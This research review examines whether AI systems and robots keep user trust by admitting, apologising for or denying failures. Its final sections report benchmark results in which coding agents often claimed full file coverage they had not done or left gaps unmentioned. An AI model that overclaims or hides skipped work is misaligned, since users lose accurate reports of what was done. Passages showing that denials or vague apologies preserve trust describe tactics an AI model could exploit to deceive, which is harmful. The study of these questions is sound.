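### Denying a failure that the user knows about

The advantage of not admitting fault may persist even after the user learns that a task has failed. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) asked people to run medicine deliveries in a simulated hospital. In each of 60 rounds, a participant either sent a robot out alone or steered it by remote control. A robot sent out alone succeeded 75% of the time. After each failure, a system administrator reported the error and the robot gave one of four kinds of message:

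- a short explanation, such as "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery"
- a long explanation, which gave the cause and what staff had done or were doing to fix it
- an apology with a promise that it would not happen again
- a denial, such as "I didn't make a mistake. No one was there to get the delivery."

The researchers assumed that a participant's trust is always in one of two states, high or low, which nobody can observe directly. They estimated from people's choices how likely trust was to switch states after each kind of event. (This is a hidden Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present state and what has just happened.)

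| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Participant steers the robot | 0.14 | 0 |

Participants with high trust had an 88% chance of keeping it after a failure if the robot denied the failure, and a 67% chance if it apologized and made a promise. But denial never restored trust that was already low, while a long explanation did so one time in ten.

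Successful deliveries restored most of the lost trust, so the long explanation's advantage matters little over time. If a participant sent the robot out alone every round and it always gave the same kind of message after a failure, the estimates imply that trust would be high about 84% of the time with denials, 79% with short explanations, 74% with long ones and 67% with apologies and promises.

High trust was bad for participants' scores, though. A robot sent out alone earned them 50 points if it succeeded and lost them 100 if it failed, an average gain of 12.5 points per delivery. Steering it themselves earned 30, so the best strategy for a high score was to steer every time. But participants in the high-trust state sent the robot alone on every simple delivery and 91% of complex ones, while those in the low-trust state did so about half the time. By keeping trust high, denials encouraged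 participants to send the robot alone, which earned them an average of 17.5 fewer points per delivery, though it also spared them the effort of steering.

The model is based on data from only 16 people. Together they played 960 rounds, with at most about 240 failures. These were divided among four messages and two states of trust, so some of the probabilities must come from only a few cases. Participants also never found out whether a denial was true. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denials to shift blame from a robot that is at fault. Since the administrator announced every failure, the study can't show what happens when a robot reports success and nobody corrects it.

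Denial can also repair trust when there is strong evidence of guilt. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) describes an experiment in which 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read news articles about a fictional energy company suspected of bribing foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, the allegations were unproven and the alleged recipients denied them. In the strong-evidence version, a hidden camera had filmed an official taking a bribe from one of the company's executives. The company then either apologized or denied everything, and the students rated it on seven-point scales.

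| | Weak evidence, apology | Weak evidence, denial | Strong evidence, apology | Strong evidence, denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 2.44 | 3.59 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Benevolence | 2.91 | 3.22 | 2.79 | 3.11 |
| Ability | 3.19 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| Willingness to depend on the company | 2.42 | 3.14 | 2.46 | 2.61 |

Fuoli and colleagues found that when the evidence was strong, denial did better than apology on integrity and benevolence, and about as well on ability and willingness to depend on the company. They had expected apology to do better.

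This seems to conflict with the accountancy experiment, in which students were less willing to hire an applicant who had denied fraud once the state board had found her guilty. The difference is probably because the footage left room for doubt. Students rated the strength of the "strong" evidence at only 4.84 out of 7, and Fuoli and colleagues suggest that this left the denial somewhat credible. They also note that Swedes tend to trust each other and the courts, which may have made the students lenient.

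Bribery is a breach of integrity, while skipping a folder is closer to a lapse in competence, like not knowing the tax code. The bribery result therefore applies more naturally when a user suspects an agent of making a false report and asks whether it did.

### How large the cost is

Confidence in the statistical model was about half a point lower, out of five, among people who learned of its errors. The adviser study found a similar difference of 0.56 in credibility: people who learned nothing about accuracy gave confident advisers 3.54, while people who learned that a hesitant adviser had been wrong every time gave 2.98. None of these experiments reported satisfaction separately. Sah and colleagues asked participants whether they liked the adviser, but combined the answer with five other ratings. The experiments therefore can't show how much less satisfied people are when a chatbot says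 it doesn't know than when it gives a confident wrong answer. People would probably be less satisfied with the honest reply, since it leaves them without an answer. If so, a developer who trained a model on ratings given right after the reply would be rewarding confident wrong answers.

However, the benefits of overclaiming depend on the user not finding out. With free feedback, the rating of the confident adviser who was wrong fell from 3.54 to 2.39, below that of the hesitant adviser. If 3.54 stands in for trust after a success report (S), 2.98 for trust after an admission (A) and 2.39 for trust after a discovered overclaim (D), overclaiming would lose its trust advantage once users discovered about 49% of false claims, since (S − A) / (S − D) = 0.56 / 1.15. This figure is rough, because the ratings come from different groups and the hesitant adviser only approximates an admission.

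When feedback had a price, too few people checked to reach that level. Only 35% of participants with a confident adviser bought feedback even once in five rounds, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Feedback was expensive, at one lottery ticket when a perfect answer earned two. But both groups paid the same price, so the confident advice must have made people less likely to check. A coding agent's false "all 40" may likewise discourage the user from opening the log that would expose it.

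## The case that performance matters more than words

The third view is that what a system says matters less than the other two views imply. An apology takes a moment to produce, and a bad system can produce one as easily as a good one, so a sensible user should ignore it and see how the next task goes.

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending it. Suppose a coding agent breaks a user's program and tells her that the fault behind the mistake has been fixed. She thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. If an unfixed agent would send the same message, it gives her no reason to change her mind, but the agent's later work does. If a fixed agent completes 90% of its tasks and an unfixed one 50%, three successes in a row make her 85% sure that the fault is gone, and a failure on the fourth task lowers that to 54%.

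Some of the earlier evidence fits this view. In the money game run by Schweitzer and colleagues, a promise sped up the recovery of trust when no lie had come before it, but within a few rounds fair returns alone had restored as much trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which pooled 69 studies with 7,769 people and found that a robot's performance predicted trust better than any other factor. A person's general tendency to trust had a correlation of only 0.22 with trust in the robot, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the other factors may still matter, and what a robot reports may affect how well people think it performs.

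Apologies change behavior, at least between people. In *Apologies Repair Trust via Perceived Trustworthiness and Negative Emotions*, participants who received an apology after a breach of trust passed more tokens to the other player than those who received none, although the apology did not fully restore their trust.

Apologies and other repairs seem to help robots less. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 experiments with 3,763 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a repair after a robot breached their trust with people who received none. Repairs had a statistically significant effect overall, and apologies and explanations worked best. But Esterwood told Hindi that the effect was "so small that it's not practically meaningful". The abstract also describes the effect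 as small, but doesn't give a figure or report how much the results varied between experiments.

### Three mistakes in a warehouse

Esterwood and Robert had earlier tested whether trust repairs keep working when a robot keeps making mistakes. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes the experiment, in which 240 participants worked with a robot in a simulated warehouse. The robot picked up a box and presented it to the participant, who checked its serial number against a display and decided whether it should go on the conveyor belt. The team had ten boxes to process, earning a point for each correct box and losing one for each incorrect box. When the robot presented the wrong box, the team lost time and could also lose points.

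The robot made three such mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None fully repaired participants' view of its ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst. In a World Economic Forum article (2023), Robert says the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out".

That conclusion may be too strong, because participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, at the end. A message could have worked after the first mistake and worn off by the third. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the robot kept making mistakes, which may have left no time for trust to recover between them. In a related study that measured trust after each mistake, Esterwood found that the repairs made a significant difference only after the second mistake.

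It's also unclear that trust should have fully recovered. A robot that picks three wrong boxes in a ten-box job is not very reliable, and anyone who trusted it as much as before would probably be trusting it too much. The experiment suggests that words can't make up for repeated failure, although they had some effect, since denials did poorly. But it doesn't compare the effect of words with the effect of better performance, because the robot made three mistakes whatever it said.

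### When the AI gets better again

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, varied both the AI's performance and its words. They asked 300 people to judge whether a simulated AI had correctly named what was in a picture. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were easy to identify, such as a circle or a cat. Others showed shapes the researchers had made up, or obscure animals such as the markhor, a wild goat.

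Nobody told participants the right answers. On familiar pictures they could nearly always tell whether the AI was right (99.7% of the time for shapes and 90.4% for animals), but on unfamiliar ones they did no better than guessing.

The AI correctly named eight of the first ten pictures, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. Before the last ten, participants received an apology, a promise to do better, a denial, a notice that the AI's model had been updated, or no message. They rated their trust in the AI on a seven-point scale after each set of ten.

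When the AI's performance got worse, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 among people judging shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 among those judging animals. People also used the AI's performance on familiar pictures to judge its answers on unfamiliar ones. If it had just named a familiar picture correctly, the odds that they would accept its answer on the next unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. Someone who would otherwise accept half of those answers would then accept a little over 60%.

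But the messages mattered too. The table shows how much trust after the last ten pictures differed between each group that received a message and the group that received none. The figures are derived from Pareek and colleagues' comparisons, which adjust for participants' earlier trust.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
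| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The AI was equally accurate in every group, so accuracy can't explain these differences. Trust was about one point higher after the update notice than after the denial, a larger difference than the drop in trust when the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users ignore words and watch results. Only 30 people per task saw each message, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The update notice was significantly better than silence, a promise or a denial, and the apology was significantly better than a denial.

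These results also show that a small average effect can be misleading. The four messages raised trust by only about 0.2 points on average compared with silence, because the denial lowered the average. The average in the meta-analysis of robot studies may hide similar differences, since some strategies worked better than others there too.

The update notice worked even though it was false, which is a little awkward for anyone who wants systems to be honest. The AI was simulated, so there was no model to update, and it improved just as much for participants who were told nothing about an update. Pareek and colleagues think the notice worked partly because it implied a cause for the errors and made them seem less deliberate. They added a six-second pause after the notice to make the update more believable.

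Supporters of the performance view can reply that the notice worked because the AI then did better. Some participants said their trust depended on seeing it improve. One who had accepted the apology lost trust again when the AI misidentified a cow. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before trying to repair trust.

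Waiting for a robot to perform better may not restore trust. Esterwood, quoted by the University of Michigan School of Information, warns that an improved robot may never get the chance to show its progress. People may already have found ways to work around it.

Later experiments don't settle how much words matter. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with instructions from a language-model assistant. Participants trusted the assistant significantly more when it communicated its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust, and communicating them early tended to work better. Researchers at TU Dortmund found that apologies and explanations from a conversational agent restored the trust people reported about equally well. But people who received explanations were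 more likely to keep using the agent, a difference that trust ratings alone would not have shown.

In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people played a game with a robot that justified its mistake, promised to do better or denied the mistake. All three responses helped to repair trust, even the denial. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), however, found that after a robot apologized, people's ratings of its communication recovered strongly but their ratings of its competence recovered only partly. It concludes that an apology isn't enough where credibility depends on the actual work.

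### Errors that users can see and errors they cannot

Small effects from repair messages would not show that honest reporting matters little, because most of these experiments tested messages about errors the user already knew about. In the warehouse experiment, participants could see that the serial numbers didn't match, whatever the robot said. In the picture task, they could see that the AI had called a rectangle a triangle. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, the user pointed out the error before the chatbot apologized, and every apology was compared only with other apologies.

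| | System does not mention the failure | System acknowledges the failure |
|---|---|---|
| User already knows | No repair | Apology or explanation |
| User does not know | Failure stays hidden | Admitted failure reveals it |

Repair experiments mostly compare the two cells in the top row. The case for honest reporting depends much more on the bottom row.

When the agent that read only 25 of 40 files says "I'm sorry I skipped the billing folder," the user learns which files still need reading, unless she had already checked the log before confronting it. That information helps her even if the apology has no effect on her trust in the agent, or lowers it. A trust score therefore measures only part of an admission's value. The rest depends on whether she can believe the agent's reports and what she does with them.

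The advice to watch what a system does is also hard to follow when its errors are hidden. Participants in the picture task coped by assuming that an AI that was good at naming cats was also good at naming obscure animals. Pareek and colleagues warn that this misleads people when the AI's accuracy differs between the two. A user who sees that an agent's code runs might likewise assume that its security review was thorough, although she hasn't checked the review.

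Pareek and colleagues could have tested how admitting hidden errors affects trust with a small change to their experiment. The AI got eight of the middle ten pictures wrong, and only five of the ten were familiar, so at least three of its errors were on pictures that participants didn't recognize. The messages acknowledged that trust had fallen but didn't identify those errors. A message such as "I named the last two animals wrongly" would have revealed errors that participants had no other way of knowing about.

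The LEGO experiment may come closer, because a builder might not notice a bad instruction until several steps later. An assistant that admitted the error early could save her from building on it. That might partly explain why early messages tended to work better, but the increase in trust doesn't show whether people valued the information or just liked being told.

A more careful version of the performance view can accommodate all this. An admission of a hidden error gives users new information about performance, and they may respond to that information in the same way regardless of its source. If so, trust should be about the same after an admitted failure as after a discovered overclaim, because in both cases the user has learned of the same failed task. Supporters of the view that admissions protect trust expect it to be higher after an admitted failure.

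If A and D are equal, the threshold given earlier, (S − A) / (S − D), becomes 100%. Overclaiming would then leave users more trusting on average unless they discovered every false claim. A developer who cared only about trust would have no reason to make a system admit failures that users might miss, and the case for admitting them would have to rest on the harm that hidden errors cause.

The picture task gives some reason to doubt that A and D are equal. The AI performed equally badly for participants who received an apology and those who received a denial, yet their trust differed by 0.55 points for shapes and 0.60 for animals. Some who received the denial said it made the AI seem deceptive. But denying an error that someone has just seen is more brazen than reporting a success that turns out to be false, so the gap might be smaller for an ordinary overclaim.

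A more direct test would use only unfamiliar animals. The AI would correct its wrong answers immediately for one group and leave them uncorrected for the other, whom the researchers would tell about the errors at the end. Both groups would then know about the same errors, so any difference in trust would have to come from how they found out.

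## Do people treat a machine's false report as dishonesty?

The argument that admitting failure protects trust is based on how people judge each other. It applies to software only if users see a machine's false report as dishonest. A user who discovers that an agent skipped files it claimed to have read may decide that it lied, or only that it made a mistake.

A small extension of the earlier formula shows how much depends on this. Let L be average trust among users who discover an overclaim and see a lie. Assume that users who see only a malfunction trust the system as much as they would after an admitted failure (A). If a share q of users see a lie, average trust after discovery is

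D = q × L + (1 − q) × A

and an admission therefore protects trust by A − D = q × (A − L). In the earlier invented example, overclaiming stopped raising average trust once users caught about 43% of false claims. If that example describes users who all see a lie, the figure rises to 60% when only half of them do and to 75% when a quarter do. (The assumption is slightly generous to overclaiming, because an agent that loses count has a fault that an agent that only skips files does not.)

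### What people will call a lie

People readily accept that a machine can lie, provided they know what it "thought". In an online experiment for *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave 333 people in the US a short story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. In some versions Ken is an experienced employee, and in others he is an advanced robot that makes its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells the guest that she isn't in the hotel.

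When the manager was in fact in her office, 92% of readers judged that Ken had lied, whether he was a person or a robot. In another version, she had slipped out without Ken knowing, so his statement was accidentally true. Even then, 75% judged that the human had lied and 64% that the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. In every version, about three quarters or more of readers thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest. They also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

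Kneer's story tells readers what Ken believed, which a user of a coding agent usually can't determine about the agent. Kneer lists three features that people associate with lying: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. In a 1981 experiment by Coleman and Kay, the speaker's belief best predicted whether people called a statement a lie, and the statement's actual falsity predicted it worst. A user who compares an agent's report with its log learns only that the report was false, the weakest of the three signs. Kneer's yes-or-no question also gave readers no reason to consider that the robot might have been faulty.

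People also don't condemn every lie they recognize. An article from Queensland University of Technology describes an online survey in which 498 people read stories about three types of robot deception. They recognized all three as deceptive, but on average they approved of one type, lies about something other than the robot itself. In one story, a medical robot lets an elderly woman with Alzheimer's believe that her husband is still alive. 58% of respondents thought such a lie was justified if it spared someone's feelings or prevented harm. This tolerance probably doesn't extend to overclaims, because they are false statements about the system's own work and seldom protect anyone except perhaps the company that sells the system.

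### When nobody explains the falsehood

A user who catches a false report has to guess why it was false. The closest experiment to this situation is *Lying About Lying*, a 2023 paper by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard. According to SciTechDaily's *Surprising Results What Happens When Robots Lie*, 341 people online and 20 in person took part in a driving simulation, most of them with a robotic assistant in the car. They had to drive a friend to the hospital, and the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, the assistant told them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under 20 miles per hour. When they arrived, they learned that there had been no police, and the simulation had them ask the assistant why it had given them false information.

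Each participant received one of five replies:

- "I am sorry that I deceived you."
- a more emotional apology that asked forgiveness for the deception
- an apology that explained the deception: the assistant had expected an upset driver to be reckless and wanted to slow the driver down
- "I am sorry."
- "You have arrived at your destination."

None of the replies fully restored trust, but the bare "I am sorry" did significantly better than the rest. Among the three replies that admitted deception, the one with an explanation worked best.

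Rogers and Webber think people assume a robot's false statement is a system error unless told otherwise. In Webber's words, people "don't yet have an understanding that robots are capable of deception". If they are right, drivers who heard only an apology thought the false police warning was a sensor fault, while drivers who heard "I deceived you" learned that it was deliberate.

If that is right, q is low for a user who finds a false report and isn't told why it was false. She would treat the overclaim as a malfunction, so an admission would have protected little of her trust. Admissions would then protect trust mainly for users who have some other reason to suspect deceit.

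The trust scores fit the explanation but don't prove it. Neither "I am sorry" nor "You have arrived at your destination" admitted to deception, yet "I am sorry" restored more trust. The apology itself must have helped, and drivers may have resented having their question ignored. The admissions also gave drivers worse news, since learning that a falsehood was deliberate ought to lower a person's trust in its source, whatever she had assumed before. A researcher could test what drivers assumed by asking them, before the assistant replied, why the warning was false.

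The result suggests that wording matters a good deal when a system confesses to an overclaim. A confession such as "I reported reading all 40 files, but I had read only 25" corrects the record without mentioning a motive, and a user who assumes errors will probably assume one here. "I deceived you" supplies the motive as well. Rogers and Webber didn't test the first kind of confession, because each of their replies either admitted deception or admitted nothing specific. Their bare apology didn't acknowledge that the warning was false.

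The finding also means that a deceptive system could benefit from being vague, which is why Rogers called it worrying. The assistant in the simulation had lied on purpose, and "I am sorry" let drivers go on thinking that it hadn't. Drivers were also already inclined to believe the assistant. People with one were 3.5 times more likely to keep to the speed limit than people without. When asked why they hadn't sped, drivers in the in-person group often said that the robot knew more about the situation than they did.

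### A robot that breaks a promise

When a machine breaks a promise, people can judge its motive from what it does next. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Each player shot at asteroids for points over ten one-minute rounds. Players occasionally received a power-up that could either blast every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds.

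Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant, but it froze them during the round anyway. It exclaimed to half the participants that it had hit the wrong button, and to the other half, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round it either apologized or denied having pushed the button. Participants got their own power-up in round 4, and the researchers recorded how many used it to freeze Echo.

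| Echo's account of the broken promise | Froze Echo in round 4 | Trust in Echo (1 to 7) | "Echo lied to me" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button, then apology | 14% | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| Wrong button, then denial | 29% | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| Deliberate, then apology | 30% | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Deliberate, then denial | 60% | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

(The figures marked "about" follow from averages that Sebo and colleagues give for larger groups.)

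Freezing Echo earned participants 58 points on average, compared with 90 for blasting the asteroids. Yet 45% of those who had seen Echo celebrate still chose to freeze it, compared with 21% of those who thought it had slipped. One participant explained, "I wanted to get Echo back for lying to me." The harm and the broken promise were the same in both cases, so people were reacting to the robot's apparent intent. This suggests that people can take a machine's breach of trust personally.

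The ratings of lying are harder to interpret. Even participants who heard that Echo had hit the wrong button, and then heard it apologize, gave 5.05 out of 7 to the statement that it had lied to them. One would expect a lower rating if people assume that machines only make mistakes. But participants may have used "lied" loosely for any broken promise, and their ratings predicted revenge poorly. The group that heard a celebration and a denial gave the same average rating as the group that heard a mistake and an apology, but retaliated four times as often.

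Echo cheered about the result, then seconds later told participants that it hadn't pushed the button. This is one of the closest parallels in these experiments to a machine's false report about its own work. Participants who heard this denial retaliated more than any other group, but they were less inclined to say that Echo had lied than participants who heard "I promised I wouldn't, and I did." As in the driving simulation, people were surest that they had been dealing with a liar when the machine admitted its bad conduct most clearly. Sebo and colleagues had worried that the denials would strike people as a second lie, but found no sign of it in these ratings.

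The anger also passed quickly. Participants had two more power-ups, in rounds 6 and 9. On average across the two, about 19% of those who had seen Echo celebrate froze it, compared with 21% of those who had seen it slip. In the money game described earlier, by contrast, people who had received false promises from a supposed human partner were still holding back several rounds later. The difference could mean that people forgive machines sooner, but Echo's opponents had also had a chance to retaliate, and twelve of them froze Echo once and never did it again.

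Each of the four groups had only 20 or 21 members, so the 60% represents 12 people. They were playing against the robot, which makes revenge a natural move. A user has no comparable way to take revenge on a coding agent, and she may want to keep using it because the work needs doing.

Some participants treated their own promises to the robot as binding. Twenty said they had promised in return not to freeze Echo, and 90% of them never did, even though Echo had broken its own promise. Among the other participants, only 52% never froze it. Those who had promised also trusted Echo more at the end, but they may have been more trusting to begin with, as Sebo and colleagues point out.

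### The same harm explained as an error or a choice

Most malfunctions don't come with a triumphant claim of success, and Kox and colleagues tested a subtler difference. Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, went on two simulated military patrols behind a partner that could detect explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half of them and a four-legged robot for the other half, and an experimenter in the next room controlled both. On each patrol, the partner first led them safely past one explosive, and then another went off a few meters ahead.

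On one patrol, the partner later said that it had failed to advise the participant correctly because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the participant to danger. The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity three times on five-point scales.

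| Explanation and quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The students' ratings of the partner's integrity fell by almost a full point after the explosion, before they had heard why it happened. Ability ratings fell about twice as far, so the students mainly suspected incompetence, but they didn't rule out a lack of integrity. If users of a coding agent react in the same way, discovering an overclaim would make them doubt its integrity somewhat, even without evidence that it was intentional. The drop in integrity ratings could also come from a general bad mood that lowered every rating, which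 would fit the earlier finding that people have trouble telling apart the qualities that trust questionnaires measure.

Almost all of this suspicion went away when the partner said its sensor was at fault. Its perceived integrity and benevolence returned nearly to their starting levels, though its perceived ability did not. When the partner instead said it had made a choice, its perceived integrity stayed where it had been after the explosion, and its perceived benevolence fell further. This supports the earlier suggestion that a late confession does less harm if it gives an innocent cause.

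Kox and colleagues were surprised that admitting to a weak sensor improved the partner's perceived ability. They suggest two reasons. First, the partner said "I failed to advise you correctly", which may have worked as an apology, and the other explanation contained nothing similar. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the partner taking responsibility, not from the error having an innocent cause. Second, several students treated the sensor as separate from the partner, even when the partner was a robot. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect". A user might likewise blame a faulty search tool and still trust the agent that used it.

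The students rated the robot and the human soldier almost identically throughout. Kox and colleagues had expected a difference, because earlier research suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. In one earlier study, people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but less harshly for a failure of integrity or benevolence. If that pattern is general, the extra damage a false report does, compared with a failure of ability, would be smaller for an agent than for an employee.

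The patrol experiment is weak evidence against that possibility. It had only 22 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Both partners were also game characters who spoke through a headset and couldn't hear a reply. The students rated the soldier only somewhat more humanlike than the robot (2.7 versus 2.2 out of 5).

The experiment is about priorities rather than honesty, since the partner that chose speed over safety never told the students anything false and its explanation was candid. Still, the experiment shows that people distinguish between a machine that can't do what they want and one whose aims differ from theirs.

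### Machines that serve someone else

An agent might stop reading files early because its vendor wants to save on computing costs. Quinn (2018), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, tested a similar conflict of interest. Students played taxi drivers who chose customers with help from an automated dispatcher called TED, which failed in one of every five trials. In one block of 200 trials, TED blamed its failures on its own shortcomings, such as a lost internet connection. In the other block, TED failed because it had given the customer to a different driver, such as one with a better rating, to help the company's reputation. TED apologized for its failures to some students and denied responsibility to the others.

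The analysis of trust covers 65 students, who rated TED from 0 to 100 after each block.

| | Failure of competence | Failure of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| TED apologized | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| TED denied responsibility | 66.8 | 71.2 |

When TED apologized, students trusted it about 8 points less if it had served the company at their expense than if it had malfunctioned. This matches the result for the accountant in the job interview, whose apology helped after a mistake but backfired after fraud. When TED denied responsibility, the difference in trust was too small to rule out chance.

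But the students don't seem to have thought of TED as unprincipled. The first 20 participants also rated its integrity, at 4.33 out of 7 after failures of competence and 4.28 after failures of integrity. A sample this small could easily miss a real difference, but the two ratings were almost the same.

TED's messages may explain this. The customer had asked for the safest driver, and TED sent one, which many people would consider good service. When TED denied responsibility, it said the company had forced its actions, so students who objected could blame the company. Users who learn that an agent overstates its work might likewise blame the developer. They may then lose trust in the developer's other products too, and a rating of one agent's integrity would not measure that loss.

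Two experiments at Utrecht University in the Netherlands used less ambiguous misconduct. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025) had people play games in a laboratory with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper played badly in one version and, according to Mélot-Chesnel's 2024 thesis on the same study, cheated in the other. Cheating reduced moral trust more (roughly, the belief that a robot is honest and means well), while bad play reduced performance trust more (the belief that it is capable and reliable).

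*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot teammate repeatedly let participants down, either morally or through poor performance. The moral failures did more to reduce moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again. The robot then apologized, denied the failure, explained it, offered compensation or stayed silent, and compensation worked best.

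So people can judge a machine's skill and its morals separately. For an overclaim, it matters which of the two they blame. In the laboratory game, Pepper was clearly cheating, so nobody had to work out whether it had lost track of the rules. A false report of "all 40" could be either dishonesty or a mistake.

In the laboratory study, people who tended to trust robots were more receptive to Pepper's apologies, and those with very high trust were far more willing to work with it again after it apologized. Denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation, whether Pepper had cheated or played badly. An agent that falsely insists its work is complete might therefore be unpleasant to deal with even if the user blames a malfunction.

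### Reports of finished work

Most integrity violations in these experiments are broken promises, cheating or choices that favor someone else. A false report that a task is complete differs from these in ways that could change the result in either direction.

A promise tells people what to expect, so they know at once when a robot breaks it, and if the robot celebrates or cheats, they can also see a motive. An agent that overstates its work shows no comparable sign and gains nothing that the user can see, which should make it easier to read the error as innocent. But a report of finished work is a statement of fact about what the agent itself did, and users may assume that it had access to the truth. It seems odder for a program to misreport which files it has just opened than for a sensor to miss an explosive. Users who think of software as good at counting may find a false count more suspicious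 than a false police warning.

The wording of a false report could also affect whether users see it as dishonest. The agent that falsely reported reading the whole payments service added that this was "not a sample". A user might accept a wrong total as a slip, but "not a sample" sounds like an answer to a doubt she hasn't raised. None of these experiments compared a false claim alone with one that included reassurance.

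*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a survey from October 2026, is closer to the work that agents do. It gave participants descriptions and short scenarios of five types of failure in which an AI agent violates a user's expectations while carrying out a task. For each type, it asked whether they had experienced it, how serious it was or would be, how easy it was to notice and what they would do about it. The answers can show which failures bother people most, but not whether people think the agent is dishonest, since a user can consider a failure serious without seeing it as dishonesty.

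Users could judge an agent's honesty better from repeated errors than from any single report. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent's reports always err toward good news, and a 90% chance that the agent just counts badly and is as likely to report too few files as too many. She then catches three wrong counts, all too high. If the agent just counts badly, three wrong counts would all be too high one time in eight, so her odds that the reports are slanted rise eightfold, and her estimate of that chance goes from 10% to 47%. A slant doesn't prove intent, because a fault or a flaw in training could also produce one, but it is harder to dismiss as random error. The drivers in the hospital simulation caught their assistant in only one false statement, so they had no such pattern to judge by.

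## Do users find out that a success claim was false?

A user must learn that a report was false before it matters whether she takes it for a lie or a malfunction. In the formula given earlier, d is the share of overclaims that users discover, and admitting failure does less to protect trust as d falls. Researchers know much more about how often agents make false claims than about how often users discover those claims are false.

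### How often agents overclaim

OverclaimBench, the set of tests by Smyth and colleagues, has five file-review tasks: planning a software team's work, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and examining three sets of program files for faults. Every model could process all the files in a task at once, and the instructions asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. An agent that skipped files could therefore have read them, and it had a chance to say that it hadn't. Each of the twelve models did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the tasks.

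The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent's log contained at least one line of text that appears only in that file, even if the agent saw nothing else in it. Another language model then compared the agent's final report with the list of opened and unopened files.

Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, meaning they either falsely claimed full coverage or did not disclose the gap. The table includes the models with the lowest and highest rates, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-luna.

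| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not disclose it | Falsely claimed full coverage | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but most of its reports on incomplete reviews did not mention the gap, so a user has no specific claim to disprove.

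The rates are high partly because the tasks are hard. Smyth and colleagues scattered the evidence for each planted defect across large collections of files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. Severe cases are much rarer in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the research group Transluce, found severe overselling in 1.8% of real coding sessions. It counted overselling as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences, so milder overclaims must be more common.

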